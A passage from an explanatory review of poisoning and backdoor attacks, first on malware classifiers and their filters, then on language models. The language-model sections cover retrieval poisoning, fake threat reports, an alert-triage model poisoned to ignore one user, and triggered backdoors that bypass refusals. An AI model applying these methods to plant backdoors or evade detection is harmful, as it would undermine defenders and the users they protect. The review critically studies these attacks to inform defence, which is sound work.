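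Filtering out 5% of a class removes more than 4,300 files, which could have included all of the roughly 3,000 poisoned ones. Instead, the filters must have removed many genuine files and left enough poison for the attack to work. They target files that are outliers or share an unusual pattern, whereas these poisoned files closely resemble ordinary programs.

The best result for any single detector came from a filter based on training errors, which cut the attack's success rate against one of the image-based detectors from 100% to 55%. The same filter slightly increased the attack's success rate against the other image-based detector, from 88.33% to 91.67%, so a defender couldn't have chosen the right filter from the type of detector alone.

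### What happened on VirusTotal

The 13 local engines were only a stand-in for VirusTotal, which has more than 70. Yang and colleagues therefore submitted 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered malware samples to VirusTotal itself, along with the originals.

The average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.90 for the benign programs and fell from 52.40 to 29.43 for the malware. The researchers had studied only 13 engines, so the drop of almost 23 suggests that their changes also affected engines they hadn't tested, perhaps because some products share technology. The table shows the label the average file would get under several labelling rules.

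| Rule for a "malicious" label | Altered benign programs | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 engines | Benign becomes malicious | Remains malicious |
| At least 5 unrelated products (EMBER2024) | Benign probably becomes malicious | Probably remains malicious |
| About 10 engines or more | Benign becomes malicious | Remains malicious |
| More than 40 engines (original EMBER) | Benign becomes unlabelled | Malicious becomes unlabelled |

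False "malicious" labels were therefore demonstrated on a working service, at least for common thresholds, but false "benign" labels were not. A benign label usually requires few or no detections, and the average altered file still had 29. Yang and colleagues estimate that fooling about 70 engines would require changing only 0.063% of a file. Their estimate assumes that the other engines are as easy to fool as the 13 they studied, and that changes made for one engine don't alert another.

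EMBER's strict rule would reject the false "malicious" label, but it would also drop the altered malware from the corpus (last row of the table). An attacker could exploit this to keep a new kind of malware out of the training data, although neither study tested this.

### Would the files reach a real training set?

Both studies assumed that a defender would collect the altered files and train on them. Lan and colleagues' attack targets detectors whose builders treat the combined verdict of VirusTotal's antivirus engines as the truth. They don't claim that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on files from VirusTotal.

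EMBER2024's labeling rules could keep out some false labels. A file that looks benign must have been rescanned at least 30 days after its first upload. Disguised malware would have to fool every engine again then, since a single new detection prevents a benign label. The rules don't require this rescan for files that engines have flagged, so a false "malicious" label could survive even if some engines have since corrected their mistake. Neither study checked how long its false labels lasted.

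Near-duplicate filtering could matter even more. Yang and colleagues created each variant by making one small change to the same altered file, so a similarity filter would probably reject many of them. If five of 100 survived, the success rate would be about 56% rather than 92%, judging by the table of results. Even 56% may be too high, because the survivors would be the variants least like the target. EMBER2024's near-duplicate filter compares only files from the same week, but a defender worried about this attack should compare files across the whole corpus.

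Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from and limiting how many similar files can enter the training data or how much weight they carry. They also recommend examining files whose labels are near the threshold or change suddenly, for instance by running them in an isolated environment. Checking for sudden changes would catch a benign program that goes from 0 to 26 detections after a tiny change, provided the defender has the original for comparison.

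## Why is poisoning aimed at a few targets hard to detect?

Suppose a defender tests each retrained detector on 48,214 clean files, about as many as in the Bi-Iocane experiment, and an attack makes the detector misclassify 60 files. If all 60 are in the test set, accuracy falls by 60/48,214, or 0.12 percentage points. A single misclassified file lowers accuracy by 0.002 points. If the targets aren't in the test set, accuracy doesn't change.

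Retraining alone can change accuracy by similar amounts. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, ran each of 32 poisoning experiments three times. The standard deviation of accuracy on clean files ranged from almost zero to 0.26 percentage points, and exceeded 0.12 points in seven of the 32 experiments. In a test set of 48,214 files, 0.26 points is about 125 verdicts. These detectors were all poisoned and three runs give only a rough estimate, so a clean detector's accuracy may vary more or less than this.

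The choice of test files also adds uncertainty. At an accuracy of 97.7%, another random sample of 48,214 files would typically give a result about 0.07 points higher or lower. A defender who trains the detector several times might be able to distinguish a drop of 0.12 points from chance variation, but couldn't tell from the drop alone what caused it.

A backdoor makes the test even less informative because it only affects files that contain the trigger. Even if the defender's test set included the attacker's existing malware, the backdoored detector would still catch it. If the test files come from the same feed as the training files, some may be poisoned benign files, which the detector would classify correctly, slightly raising its accuracy.

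### How correctly labelled files create a backdoor

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a source of the defender's training data. The programs are still harmless, so the label "benign" is correct. The detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of benign software. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware, and the attack succeeds if the trigger outweighs the malware's other features.

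A linear detector shows why this works. Let s be a file's malware score, p = 1/(1 + e^−s) the detector's estimate that the file is malicious, and w the trigger's weight in the score. The training loss on a benign file is −log(1 − p). If the file contains the trigger, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is p. In each training step, the poisoned files therefore push w down in proportion to

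sum of p over all poisoned files

How hard the poisoned files push down w, the weight the detector gives the trigger, depends on how many there are and how malicious each one looks without the trigger. A harmless program that the detector gives a 2% probability of being malicious (p = 0.02) hardly affects w, because the detector already classifies it correctly. One with p = 0.85 pushes w down more than 40 times as hard. Genuine malware with the same pattern would push w back up, but there may be very little of it.

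Decision trees and neural networks learn differently, but poisoning affects them in a similar way. According to Severi and colleagues, the poisoned files create a dense group of benign examples in one part of the feature space, and the detector adjusts its boundary to fit them. The boundary shifts most easily where there are few genuine files or where the detector is unsure.

### Poison that resembles ordinary software

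Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, using 6,000 poisoned benign files, equal to 1% of that number. When they could change any feature, the most effective trigger got more than 97% of malware past a boosted-tree detector. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 points on average.

Those changes were made to the rows of numbers that describe each program. The researchers' tool for altering real Windows programs could control only 17 of the 2,351 features, and the attack success rate fell to between 17% and 44%, depending on the trigger. When the researchers ran altered programs in an isolated environment, the benign programs all kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully altered malware still worked as malware.

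They then tried three filters on the training data. One of them, an isolation forest, splits the data repeatedly at random thresholds and treats a file as an outlier if it ends up alone after only a few splits. This finds poison only if the poison is more unusual than genuine software, and benign software is so varied that many harmless files are unusual too.

The clustering filter looks for compact groups of files, because files with the same trigger should lie close together. But genuine software also forms compact groups, for example when a developer releases many versions of one program.

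The third filter, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the files differ most and removes those furthest out along it. Each file x gets the score

[(x − μ) · v]²

where μ is the average file and v is that direction. The filter works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the data. If a share ε of the files is shifted by a distance d, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance. With 6,000 poisoned files among about 306,000 labelled benign, d would have to be about seven times the standard deviation of genuine files in their most variable direction. If only 0.1% of the files were poisoned, it would have to be about 32 times. A trigger that changes a few features is unlikely to move a file that far in a varied corpus.

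The table shows the results for the boosted trees with two triggers, both limited to the 17 features. One trigger uses rare values, and the other uses values that already occur together in real benign programs.

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Genuine benign files removed | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,184 (4%) | 40.7% | 0.8% |
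| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 (64%) | 102,251 (34%) | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 (16%) | 45,000 (15%) | 40.7% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary combination | Isolation forest | 204 (3%) | 8,927 (3%) | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| Ordinary combination | Clustering | 1,607 (27%) | 115,282 (38%) | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary combination | Spectral signatures | 328 (5%) | 45,000 (15%) | 16.8% | 20.7% |

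The isolation forest removed all the poisoned files whose trigger used rare values, along with a modest number of genuine files. It did no better than random removal when the trigger was an ordinary combination of values, and the other two filters did worse. But this trigger was much less effective, succeeding only 17% of the time before any filtering.

The isolation forest's good result also depended on the researchers giving it only the 32 features that mattered most to the detector. When it used all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

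### Does an attacker have to choose between strength and stealth?

In Severi and colleagues' results, the trigger that was hardest to find did the least damage, which suggests a trade-off. Utomo and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the trigger's features fixed and varying only their values. They also compared randomly chosen benign files with benign files that resemble malware. The results in this table are for a total poisoning ratio of 1%, and "found" is the share of poisoned files that an isolation forest flagged.

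| Corpus | Benign files poisoned | Rare values: success | Rare values: found | Values that fit together: success | Values that fit together: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Random | 77.7% | 100% | 28.8% | 3.6% |
| EMBER | Malware-like | 97.9% | 100% | 79.3% | 1.1% |
| EMBER2024 | Random | 15.7% | 100% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| EMBER2024 | Malware-like | 99.1% | 100% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

Less visible values weakened the attack when the files were random. With malware-like files they weakened it less, and on EMBER2024 hardly at all. The 79.3% result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. The success rates are for detectors trained on unfiltered data, so the 99.1% rate would not apply if a defender removed every poisoned file with rare values before training.

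The researchers set the isolation forest to flag 2% of the files, so picking files at random would find about 2% of the poison. Finding 1.1% or 2.8% is no better than chance, but 10.3% is about five times the chance rate. Other filters found more. For example, the researchers consider two of the less visible triggers the best compromises, and clustering caught between 26.5% and 43.7% of the poison from these triggers when they used malware-like files.

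Spectral signatures worked much better in Utomo and colleagues' experiment than in the older one, catching between 58.7% and 97.7% of the poison that had more conspicuous values. One possible reason is that Utomo and colleagues first put all the features on a common scale. Without this step, a feature with very large numbers, such as file size, can account for most of the variation and hide differences in the other features. A filter's weak results may therefore be due to how someone set it up, as well as to how carefully the poison was hidden.

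All of this took place in feature space. Utomo and colleagues didn't build any altered programs, and they tested only boosted trees.

### Making harmless files look malicious

An attacker may not find enough benign files that naturally resemble malware. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates them by altering harmless programs so that they look suspicious to the existing detector, then adds the trigger. This is the reverse of ordinary evasion, which alters malware to look harmless. A search program produces *RAMP*'s alterations, so the poisoned files are generated samples, but no generative model is involved.

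The researchers further trained two existing neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, using 32,000 Windows files. When 1% of the files (320) were poisoned, the trigger alone succeeded 5.5% of the time against one of the networks, MalConv. With the suspicious-looking files, success rose to 73.0% or 65.4%, depending on where the alterations were made. Accuracy on clean files fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

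These are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so an attacker couldn't count on a particular outcome. Xin and colleagues also report success above 90% at this ratio, but that figure comes from more favourable individual results. Against the second network, a newer version of MalConv, success rose only from 9.6% to about 14%, well within the variation between runs.

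The existing detector gave the poisoned files an average malware score of about 0.85, but antivirus engines rarely flagged them. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 files of each of the two kinds to VirusTotal, where they averaged about 0.5 detections each. Only 1% reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for a malicious label. EMBER2024 requires zero detections for a benign label, so some of the other files would have received no label. Judging by the averages, at least half would have counted as benign.

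Suspicious-looking files also undermine detection based on training loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, sets aside the files with the lowest loss early in training. It relies on the detector learning poisoned files unusually quickly, because the trigger offers an easy shortcut to the right label. RAMP's poisoned files are harder to learn because most of their features suggest "malicious".

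The method set aside 1% of the training files, so a random selection would have included about three of the 320 poisoned ones. It selected none of them for the first detector and eight for the second. Making the detectors unlearn the selected files then did more harm than the attack. The first detector's accuracy on clean files fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and the backdoor still worked. The second detector no longer let malware with the trigger through, but it was right only half the time on clean files, as it would be if it labeled every file malicious.

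### Inspecting the finished detector

A defender who can't find the poisoned files can examine the trained model instead. One method, MNTD, trains thousands of small models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors. It then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses to chosen inputs. The defender can use that classifier to check a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

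In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested MNTD on the stealthiest attack by Severi and colleagues. MNTD reached a ROC AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So although the poison resembled ordinary software, it changed the model in a way that MNTD could detect. However, the poisoning ratio was 4%, and the change might be harder to detect at 1%.

Yang and colleagues reasoned that the mark was large because the backdoor worked for anyone's malware. A malware author has little reason to protect other authors' programs. Their own attack therefore looks for a trigger m that works only together with features that the author's malware already shares. If f* is the poisoned detector, the trigger should meet three conditions:

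- f*(author's malware + m) = benign
- f*(other malware + m) = malicious
- f*(benign software + m) = benign

In a test on 149,534 Android apps, the attack poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten malware families, the poisoned detector missed between 74% and 98% of the protected malware that a detector trained without the poison had caught. Its F1 score on clean apps stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, compared with 92.6% for the unpoisoned detector.

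The trigger wasn't always selective, and also got between 9% and 66% of other malware past the detector. The worst results came from families that share many features with other malware, because little sets them apart. In a test on three families, the researchers also trained the detector on about two-thirds of the protected files, without the trigger and correctly labelled malicious. The attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time, so training on a malware family's older files doesn't remove the backdoor.

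MNTD hardly detected the selective attack. Its AUC was between 0.518 and 0.545 for three families, compared with 0.960 for an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of detector. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because MNTD's training examples for the ordinary backdoor used only the features most typical of benign apps, where that trigger was, while its examples for the selective attack had to cover all 10,000 features. But when Yang and colleagues limited the triggers to changes they could make in real apps and gave MNTD the list of 2,171 features those changes could affect, its AUC was still between 0.476 and 0.515.

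Yang and colleagues also tried STRIP, which mixes a suspicious file with many clean ones. If the verdict stays the same in nearly every mixture, a trigger may be controlling it. STRIP reached an AUC of 0.801 against the ordinary backdoor and between 0.396 and 0.486 against the selective one. This result fits the design of the selective attack, because its trigger needs the rest of the malware's features and loses its effect when mixing changes them. They report that two other methods, including one that clusters a neural network's internal responses, also failed.

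### Hiding one piece of malware

A defender could test the model on known malware instead of inspecting it. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) kept 20 samples from each of 234 malware families and compared detection before and after retraining. They treated a drop of more than 20 points in the detection of any family as a sign of poisoning. The check caught 99.23% of attacks on whole families when the detector used boosted trees.

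The check fails when the attacker hides only one malware file. In the "instance poisoning" attack that Shapira and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a trigger to that file and to the benign files most similar to it. The rest of the malware family has no trigger, so the detector still catches those files and the check finds nothing.

According to the paper's summary, this attack reduced detection from 99.23% to 0%. The 99.23% seems to be a mistake, because elsewhere in the paper it is the success rate of the family check. The average amount of poison the attack needed is better evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested 23,400 pieces of malware, using EMBER's 600,000 training files.

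| Highest detection rate of the chosen malware | Boosted trees: poisoning ratio | Boosted trees: accuracy | Neural network: poisoning ratio | Neural network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 97.85% | 3.7% | 95.42% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 97.54% | 5.2% | 95.26% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 97.12% | 7.5% | 94.91% |

Hiding one piece of malware at a time with complete success took about 52,000 poisoned files for the boosted trees and 45,000 for the neural network. Clean accuracy also fell by about 0.8 points, to 97.87% for the trees and 95.72% for the network, which meant more than 1,500 extra errors among the 200,000 test files. That drop is about three times the largest standard deviation that Utomo and colleagues found, so a defender would have reason to investigate.

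The attack worked on real programs. At a poisoning ratio of 8%, both detectors let through several altered samples of the WannaCry ransomware, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.5 points.

Shapira and colleagues tested three ways of recognising triggered malware. As expected, the family check was useless. At its most sensitive setting with the boosted trees, it caught 73% of attacks but raised a false alarm 70% of the time. Another method used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features and then rebuilds them. After training on clean benign files, it should rebuild a triggered file's features less accurately.

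The researchers consider the third method, out-of-distribution detection, the most promising. It gives each file the score

1 − max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the detector's estimate that the file is malicious. A high score means that the detector is unsure, which may be a sign of an unfamiliar file. This method caught 44% of triggered malware with a false positive rate of 15%, and 57% with a rate of 20%.

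Those false positive rates would be far too high for a security product. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method the researchers recommend caught only 0.02% of triggered malware, while the autoencoder caught 15.7% at a rate of 1.3%. The autoencoder looks better for practical use, although neither is reliable. A successful backdoor makes the detector classify the malware as benign with high confidence, so a score based on the detector's uncertainty is poorly suited to this attack.

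### Do drift detectors notice?

Some defenders already use a drift detector, a second model that compares new files with the training data and sends the most unusual ones to analysts. Getting malware past the classifier doesn't help the attacker much if an analyst then examines it.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested both models together. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the malware wasn't among the 500 files that had drifted most. Analysts reviewing those 500 files would have examined 8% of a month's 6,212 Windows files or 12% of a month's 4,103 Android apps.

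One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder that also keeps files of the same class close together. It gives a file this anomaly score for each class:

|d − m| / (b · m)

Here d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance of the training files, and b is a constant. A file counts as drifted if it has a high score for both the benign and the malicious class.

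Against the classifier alone, 100 poisoned Windows files gave the attack a success rate between 87% and 100%, depending on how the researchers made the trigger. Adding 900 more made little difference. Against the classifier and CADE together, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the success rate, which the researchers show in charts without exact figures.

They attribute the decline to the limited space around the centre of the benign class. The autoencoder has to keep files distinguishable to rebuild them. As poisoned files accumulate, it runs out of room near the centre and moves files containing the trigger outwards. In one Windows experiment, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 when the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. In another, with a larger autoencoder, the average distance fell from 0.172 to 0.143. The explanation fits some of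 the results, but defenders can't assume that more poison will always make an attack visible.

Transcendent, the other drift detector, measures how far a file is from the boundary between the classes. A file can be far on the benign side without resembling any real benign program, and Transcendent may then treat it as typical. CADE is more likely to flag such a file because it is far from the centre of the benign class.

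The trigger in this experiment was so strong that it often worked without any poisoning. With the largest changes allowed, 96% to 100% of the altered Windows malware got past an unpoisoned classifier. The results therefore show how drift detectors respond to triggered malware, but not how much poisoning helped it get through.

Drift detection can also help poison enter the training data. In this study, as in some real retraining designs, the defender adds the most drifted files to the next training set. An attacker would therefore want the poisoned benign files to look unfamiliar and the later malware to look familiar.

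### Traces that an attack can leave

Attackers who need many files often leave evidence in the files. The clearest example is near-identical variants, such as the VirusTotal ransomware samples. These variants can get past a filter that compares each file's label with those of its neighbours, but a search for large groups of similar files would still find them.

Poisoning can also leave odd combinations of features. Severi and colleagues found that when they chose each of a trigger's values separately, no genuine file matched the combination once it had three or four features. If thousands of programs from unrelated developers share a combination that no trusted program has, that is strong evidence of poisoning. The less visible triggers matched hundreds or thousands of genuine files, so their presence alone is weak evidence. A sudden increase in files with such a combination could still be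 suspicious, but the defender would have to know which combination to count. Even 17 features can form more than 130,000 subsets, before considering the features' values.

Labels can also reveal an attack. Xin and colleagues tried building poisoned files with pieces of real malware, but the attack didn't work. Of these files, 97% were flagged by at least five antivirus engines, so EMBER2024's rule would have labeled them malicious. Unstable or borderline verdicts are a similar warning sign.

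Poisoned files from the more successful version of RAMP are harder to spot. They work because the current detector scores them as suspicious while antivirus engines label them harmless. A defender can look for this disagreement by scoring new files before training on them. However, the detector's ordinary false alarms show the same disagreement, and they are among the most useful files for improving it. Removing every such file would block much of the poison but would also prevent the detector from learning to correct its false alarms.

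## What happens when language models in security learn from poisoned text?

Language models that sort alerts or answer analysts' questions learn from text, much of it written by outsiders. Anyone can post in a forum or start a security blog. Companies and independent researchers publish threat reports, which describe an attack and the group thought to be behind it. Vulnerability entries, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records, describe flaws in particular products. Alerts come from the defender's own tools, but they include details that an intruder can influence, such as a program's name. Analysts' notes are the hardest for an attacker to influence, though an analyst may copy a false claim into them from any of these sources.

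Dozens of antivirus engines give verdicts on program files, but reports have no such check. A false statement about who carried out an attack can look exactly like a true one.

Attackers have already published fake security writing. In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered that government-backed attackers were using fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits to target security researchers. The campaign isn't evidence that anyone tried to poison a model.

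### Learning a text and looking it up

A security assistant can learn from a text during training, or it can retrieve the text when somebody asks a question. Training changes the model's parameters, so deleting a false report afterwards doesn't undo what the model learned. In retrieval, a search program finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the question without changing the parameters, so deleting a false report keeps it from affecting the next answer.

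The two also differ in how well a large corpus protects them. To be retrieved, a poisoned passage only has to outrank others on the same subject, so millions of unrelated passages make little difference. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested an attack on collections of 100,000 to 21 million passages, mostly drawn from Wikipedia. Poisoned passages reached the top ten results for 86.4% of questions in the smallest collection and 74.2% in the largest. The rate at which the attack changed the model's answers fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, perhaps because genuine passages among the results contradicted the poisoned ones. According to a survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

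These figures describe retrieval, so they don't show how many documents it takes to poison training. But a false claim from retrieved text can become training data if an analyst saves a misleading answer as a case note and the team later fine-tunes a model on its notes.

### Fake threat reports from GPT-2

In 2021, researchers tested whether a language model could write convincing false threat reports. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on advanced hacking groups. They gave it the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian. Another named the right software product but the wrong version and kind of attack.

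Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 texts, half of them real and half generated. This table shows all 560 judgments.

| | Judged true | Judged fake | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 | 74% |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 | 79% |

The professionals accepted most of the fakes, but also most of the real texts. They were right 47.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. (The researchers also give an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match their own counts.) The result shows that the professionals couldn't tell fake texts from real ones, not that they found the fakes especially convincing.

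The professionals also couldn't use a search engine during the test, and many real reports contain claims that nobody could confirm from memory. An analyst at work could look up who published a report and whether other sources agree. The test included no fakes written by people, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 deceived the professionals better than a human author would have.

### What the fake reports did to a knowledge graph

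The researchers then fed generated text to a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between named things. One part of the program finds names and phrases in a report and classifies them, for example as a campaign or an attack technique. Another part identifies the relationships between them. If a report describes a group using a certain tool, the program adds a link from the group to the tool.

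One example was a false sentence about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers compromised the maker of widely used network monitoring software. The program extracted two meaningless "attack techniques" from the sentence, one being clicking an icon, and linked both to the hack. A search for the hack's techniques then returned two true answers and two false ones, and a search for campaigns that involved clicking an icon returned SolarWinds.

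The demonstration shows that the program didn't check whether a sentence was true before storing it. The researchers describe only this example, so we can't tell how often false reports would get through. They also didn't train a detector on the poisoned graph. They argue that false links could lead to wrong alerts or bad detection rules, which is plausible, but they demonstrated harm only to the graph itself.

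GPT-2's errors were also largely accidental. An attacker would usually want to put a particular false claim in the graph, for example that a malicious server is harmless. The researchers suggest generating a plausible report and then replacing selected names or addresses, but they left this for later work. A person could make the same replacements in a copy of a real report without a language model.

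Work with newer models has been slow to appear. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) lists a 2023 paper by Song, Tian and colleagues on generating fake threat reports with GPT-Neo, another open model that is now old. Current models would probably make fakes even harder to detect by eye, because the fakes that the professionals caught in 2021 contained more language errors than the ones they missed, and newer models make far fewer such errors.

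### Recording where a claim came from

A defender who can't judge a claim by how fluently it is written can check where it came from. *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs* proposes storing this information, called provenance, in the graph, so that each link records the report it came from. An analyst could then remove every link that depends on a false report, or retrieve only the links that several sources support. An earlier proposal gives each source a reputation score that people and programs can use to decide how much to trust it.

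Counting sources works only if they are independent. Ten blogs that repeat one false report would look like ten confirmations unless the graph also records who copied whom. An attacker can also earn a good reputation with accurate posts before publishing the false one. Provenance helps most while the claim is still a separate entry in a database. Once a model has trained on the report, the defender can still identify the bad text but can't simply delete its influence.

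### An alert sorter that dismissed one user's alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tests poisoned fine-tuning on a security task. The paper describes a hypothetical team at a critical infrastructure operator that uses a language model to discard harmless alerts. The team replaces it with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, without knowing that somebody has trained the new version to dismiss every alert about one user.

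The researchers wrote 1,000 simplified alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each contained a user's name and a short description. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts about the target user and labelled them all benign. They added 100 of these to the 1,000 ordinary alerts, so that about 9% of the combined set was poisoned, and kept the other 100 for testing. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, and restricted the models' answers to "benign" or "malicious" during training.

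| Model | Llama: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Llama: target's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen: accuracy on ordinary alerts | Qwen: target's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean alerts | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all the target's malicious alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen describe this as a perfect backdoor in a model that otherwise seems much better than the original. But a program that called every alert benign would dismiss them all too. On data that is 85% benign, it would be about 85% accurate, slightly better than either poisoned model.

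The exact figures support this explanation. Suppose the original Qwen model called every alert malicious, which would be consistent with it never calling the target's alerts benign. Its accuracy of 17.3% would then be the share of malicious alerts in the test, and a model that called every alert benign would score 82.7%. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, although they differ in size and design.

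The match isn't proof, because models can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. The size of the test set is also unclear. The described split leaves 100 ordinary alerts for testing, but no model can get 17.3% of 100 alerts right. A set of 150 would fit every accuracy figure in the table.

The training data also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. About 40% of the malicious alerts were the target's and were mislabelled, while the other 60% were labelled correctly. A model that recognised malicious alerts but ignored names should still have leaned towards "malicious" for them. A model that had trouble recognising malicious alerts would be more likely to call everything benign. Qwen apparently had this trouble, since even its clean version was only about three percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "benign".

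Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report the poisoned models' recall for other users, which would show whether the models had learned something about the target. They had if they still caught most malicious alerts about everyone else, but if they caught none, the poison had made them useless as detectors, and a security team would soon notice. The paper also doesn't report what happens when the same alert appears with a different name, which would be an even more direct test.

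The clean version of Qwen already dismissed 71% of the target's malicious alerts, so poisoning can account for only 29 percentage points of the final 100%. For Llama it accounts for 80 points, which is much stronger evidence that the poisoned labels had an effect, though not that the effect was limited to one user. Poisoning also lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points. A team would see this loss if it fine-tuned its own clean version for comparison, but would see a large improvement if it compared the poisoned model only with the original.

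Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that real alerts are far more varied than their synthetic ones. No one else seems to have replicated their experiment yet. The experiment gives reason not to choose a model by its benchmark accuracy alone, but it doesn't establish that 100 wrong labels can hide a single user's activity.

### The 250-document result

The result mentioned earlier, that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, comes from a much larger experiment with better controls. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model received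 over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested this on 300 prompts by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

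The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The next table compares the number of poisoned documents with the percentage of training text they make up, using their average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
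|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Collecting more training data would protect a model if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of it, but if a fixed number of documents is enough, more data gives them more places to plant the same 250 documents.

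The linear detector described earlier helps explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough. Only training files that contain the trigger can change its weight directly. A million clean documents without the trigger phrase don't contradict what a language model learns about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that remains.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting more of them in each training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps containing poisoned samples to learn the behaviour.

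### Fixed numbers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to how a security team would build an alert sorter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share. They summarise the results with this formula:

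attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training samples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The poisoning ratio falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the number of poisoned samples rises only slightly, so "near-constant" describes it more accurately than "constant".

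The formula is only a rough description, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well. For another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, their fitted formula implies an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but in the experiments it took 50 to 90. The number needed also depends on how strongly each example changes the model. With 1,000 training samples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to a sixteenth of its highest value.

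These experiments include the controls that the alert study lacks. The researchers also tested harmful requests with no trigger and with a phrase that resembled the trigger. When 100 of one model's 1,000 training samples were poisoned, it complied with 96% of requests containing the trigger, 7% of those containing the similar phrase, and none of those without a trigger. The model had therefore learned to respond to the trigger rather than to comply with everything.

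The behaviours tested were simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. It also doubts that the number of documents is an attacker's main difficulty, because the attacker first has to get text into the training set, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The 250-document models also had no later safety training, which can weaken a backdoor.

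### When clean data strengthens the poison

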